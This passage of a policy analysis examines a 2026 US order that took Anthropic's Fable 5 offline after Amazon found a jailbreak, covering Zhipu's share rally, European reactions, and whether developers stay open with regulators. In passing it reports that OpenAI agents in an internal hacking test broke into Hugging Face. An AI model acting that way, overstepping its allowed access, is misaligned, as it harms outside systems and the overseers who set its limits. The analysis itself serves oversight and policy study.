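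It is much harder to show that the order caused the rise. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order, so the market reacted to both events on Monday. JPMorgan also raised its target price for the shares that day, and Bank of America advised clients to buy them. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026) credits the model in its headline and mentions the order as a coincidence, while Quartz puts the order first.

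MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, rose 7.4% that Monday, while Zhipu rose 32.8%. If investors had simply expected customers to leave American models for Chinese ones, the two gains should have been closer. The difference suggests that much of Zhipu's gain came from something particular to Zhipu, such as its new model. The comparison is rough, though, because JPMorgan cut its view of MiniMax that day, and investors may have thought Zhipu's coding model was a closer substitute for Fable 5.

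Even if the order caused all of Monday's rise, that accounts for HK$360 of the total HK$1,077, or about a third. The later jumps followed news about GLM-5.2, when investors had already known about the order for days. On 22 June, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) linked the rise to a web development ranking in which only Fable 5 scored higher. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) gives another cause, the Chinese government's efforts to spread AI use and make it easier for AI companies to list their shares.

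The two main causes may also have strengthened each other. Toyo Keizai's *｢中国版アンソロピック｣智譜AIの時価総額20兆円超えは妥当なのか* (2026) points out that with Fable 5 switched off, the second-place model became the best in that ranking that programmers could use. If so, the rise can't be correctly divided between the order and the model, because each helped Zhipu more than it would have without the other.

The price after the order ended also leaves the size of the order's effect unclear. By 7 July, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026), it had fallen to HK$1,610, still 47% above its level on 12 June. It may have fallen because investors had counted on Fable 5's absence, but early shareholders were also about to be free to sell. The order very likely contributed to the rise on 15 June, but the evidence doesn't show that it doubled Zhipu's value.

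Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, suggested that cheap Chinese models might benefit from the ban. The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge* reported that the investment bank Jefferies doubted Chinese developers would earn much from it, because most companies use AI through a developer's own service and do not run open models themselves. Sales figures or counts of model use from before and after June would be better evidence of whether customers switched than either prediction.

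American rivals may have gained from Anthropic's trouble, but one of them, OpenAI, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on 26 June after talks with the administration.

### Other governments

European politicians took the order as a warning about depending on AI that others control. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that British policy put safety ahead of building AI capacity.

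In the days after the order, European politicians called for national control of AI, or "sovereign AI", which many of them already wanted. Their main point was that the US government had shown it could withdraw an American model from the whole world in one evening, without consulting its allies. That point applies even though a hospital that began using Fable 5 on 9 June had hardly had time to come to depend on it. A researcher trying to find out whether the order changed anything beyond speeches would have to look for contracts that governments moved to European suppliers, or public money for computing that they approved, because of the order. The politicians' statements came too early to be evidence of either.

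### What acting achieved

The order's defenders can point to several benefits, and for each it matters whether it would have happened anyway.

By its own figures, Anthropic fixed the weakness that Amazon had found. It knew about the finding before the order, so it might have fixed the weakness anyway. But Anthropic considered the finding minor and had little reason to accept more false alarms to fix it. The order at least made the fix more urgent.

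The government also obtained promises of earlier and wider access to new models. Anthropic says some of this continues earlier work, including ten weeks of talks about the executive order of 2 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the company has also opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. A team will watch the most important reporting channels around the clock. If another company finds a jailbreak, news of it may reach the right people faster through these arrangements than through a chance remark on a phone call.

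The work on a shared severity scale is probably the benefit most closely connected to the dispute. Anthropic says the events of June showed that the industry needed a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Officials could use such a scale to compare the next finding with earlier ones.

Finally, the administration showed it was willing to restrict a leading American product. An official said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, perhaps because it feared a similar order.

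A threat improves behaviour only if companies know how to avoid it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and still lost it three days after launch, and Anthropic and the government dispute whether the company then refused to cooperate. Another developer can't tell from their accounts whether it should test more, give in sooner or stay on good terms with the White House. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that companies would now compete for political favour instead of building better products. Chilson's claim is a prediction too, but unclear standards do make political favour more valuable.

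### The cost of waiting

Governments and companies can also err by dismissing narrow evidence. OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after several warning signs, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. Each sign was a single incident, but pausing an internal test would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing a public product.

Delay also makes a restriction more disruptive. Customers had three days to build on Fable 5 before the order. After six months, many more would have relied on it, and officials would have found it harder to switch off. This is a reason to decide quickly if a finding will probably lead to a restriction eventually.

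Some losses continue after a shutdown. If an intelligence service had used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software on 10 June, it would still have known about the flaw on 13 June. Restricting a model quickly limits how many flaws an attacker can find with it, but those already found remain dangerous until the bank fixes them.

The harm caused by restricting a model is much easier to see than the harm caused by waiting. Customers who lose access know exactly when it happened and whom to blame, while the victim of a break-in may never learn that an AI model helped, let alone which one. Public complaints will therefore tend to make restrictions look worse than they are, even when everyone reports honestly.

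### Prevented harm and false alarms

No publicly reported attack has been traced to Amazon's technique. That could be because the order prevented one, as an official might argue, or because there was nothing to prevent, as Anthropic might argue.

A quiet period reveals little about whether a finding was serious, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that officials receive 1,000 findings like Amazon's, of which 200 are serious and 800 are false alarms. If the models stay online and 30% of the serious findings lead to a visible attack within 18 days, there are 60 attacks. That leaves 940 quiet cases, of which 140, or 15%, are serious. So 18 quiet days lower the chance that a finding was serious only from 20% to 15%.

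Suppose the government shuts down every model at once and prevents nine in ten of those attacks. Only six take place, and 194 of the 994 cases without an attack are serious, or 19.5%, so officials learn almost nothing from the absence of an attack. They learn less from what happens after a restriction when it works better. If the shutdown prevented every attack, the figure would stay at exactly 20%.

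The "millennium bug" led to the same argument. Companies and governments spent heavily to stop computers from misreading the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Critics noted that countries that spent much less also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries used software that others had already repaired. Comparing places that acted with places that did not is useful, but it fails when one place's precautions also protect another. The June order can't be assessed this way either, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which left no comparison group.

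Records of what people knew and did can be more informative than the outcome.

| Record | What would suggest prevented harm | What would suggest a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's prompts, tried on harder tasks with the original safeguards | Fable 5 does things that weaker models cannot | It does no more than they can |
| Fable 5's usage logs for 9 to 12 June | People other than testers were using the technique to attack real targets | Only testers used it |
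| Officials' written reasons from before the order | They describe a specific threat that later evidence confirms | Later evidence contradicts them |
| Intelligence about the China-linked group suspected of access to Mythos | Agencies confirm the access and what the group did with it | The suspicion came from a mistake |
| Attempts that the new classifier has blocked since 1 July | Many accounts try the technique on real targets | Hardly anyone does |

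The harder tasks would be the most useful of these tests, and someone could still run them if Anthropic has kept the original safeguards. CAISI tested those safeguards, so it may already have part of the answer. Anthropic's 30-day limit on keeping the logs would have passed by about 12 July, so they may be gone unless it set them aside. When a government restricts a model, it should order the developer that same day to preserve such data.

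The number of blocked attempts is weaker evidence of how dangerous the weakness was. Attackers who knew that Anthropic had fixed it would have no reason to try it, so the count could be low even if the danger was real.

Four House members asked for some of these records in June, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Written reasons are valuable mainly when they are dated before the outcome is known. If officials explain the order only after they know that nothing happened, they can choose an explanation that fits. Writing down a forecast such as "we expect this group to use the model against these targets within a month" exposes officials to being proved wrong, and others can learn from the result.

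One case will still leave room for doubt, and a government would learn much more from a register of many. The register should include findings that officials decided not to act on, because any harm they failed to prevent would appear there. Serious findings are more likely to lead to restrictions, so simply comparing the cases where officials acted with those where they didn't would be misleading. An investigator could instead compare what happened after findings just above and just below the threshold for action, which would be more similar. Officials would need to grade findings before deciding whether to act, which is another use for a severity scale.

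### Whether harsh responses make companies less open

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was among the critics who immediately warned that the order could make developers less transparent with the government, Nolan reports. An anonymous lawyer, speaking to Bloomberg Government, went further and asked why any other developer would want to collaborate if Anthropic believed the government's testing was inaccurate and still suffered such drastic action.

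The companies kept collaborating. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the administration's testing framework in late July and sent edits, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). A White House official said many more companies were involved. OpenAI later submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Amazon joined Anthropic in drafting the severity scale.

This is good evidence against the lawyer's prediction that developers might refuse to take part, but much weaker evidence about how candid they are. A company can attend every meeting while its lawyers advise staff to write less down, and a developer that fears an export order has good reason to appear cooperative. Taking part also gives it a chance to influence the rules.

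OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in is the nearest thing to evidence that the June order discouraged disclosure. But OpenAI says it was checking the facts, a different government had issued the order, and there is no similar case from before June for comparison. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face incident the day after it recognised its own role.

To measure whether the government's action discouraged developers from reporting problems, someone would have to compare their reports to the government before and after June. The comparison would cover how many problems developers reported voluntarily, how quickly and in how much detail they reported them, and how often an outsider reported a problem first. Officials hold most of these figures and could publish totals without naming anyone. The totals would still leave out any problem that a developer successfully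 hid.

The effect probably depends on what the government punishes. Developers become less likely to report flaws if it punishes the flaws harshly, and more likely if it punishes concealment harshly. Suppose that reporting a flaw costs a developer $10 million in lost sales and repairs, and that if the developer keeps quiet, there is a one in five chance that someone else will find and report the flaw. A company that cares only about money will report the flaw if being caught concealing it would cost more than $50 million. If the government responds to every reported flaw with a shutdown that raises the cost of reporting to $100 million, that threshold rises to $500 million.

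Better outside testing also encourages developers to report problems, because hidden ones are more likely to be found. Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in only a few days, so a developer would be unwise to count on hiding a similar flaw in a model already on sale. Problems in an unreleased model are much easier to hide, and that is where a government depends most on what the developer and its employees choose to tell it.
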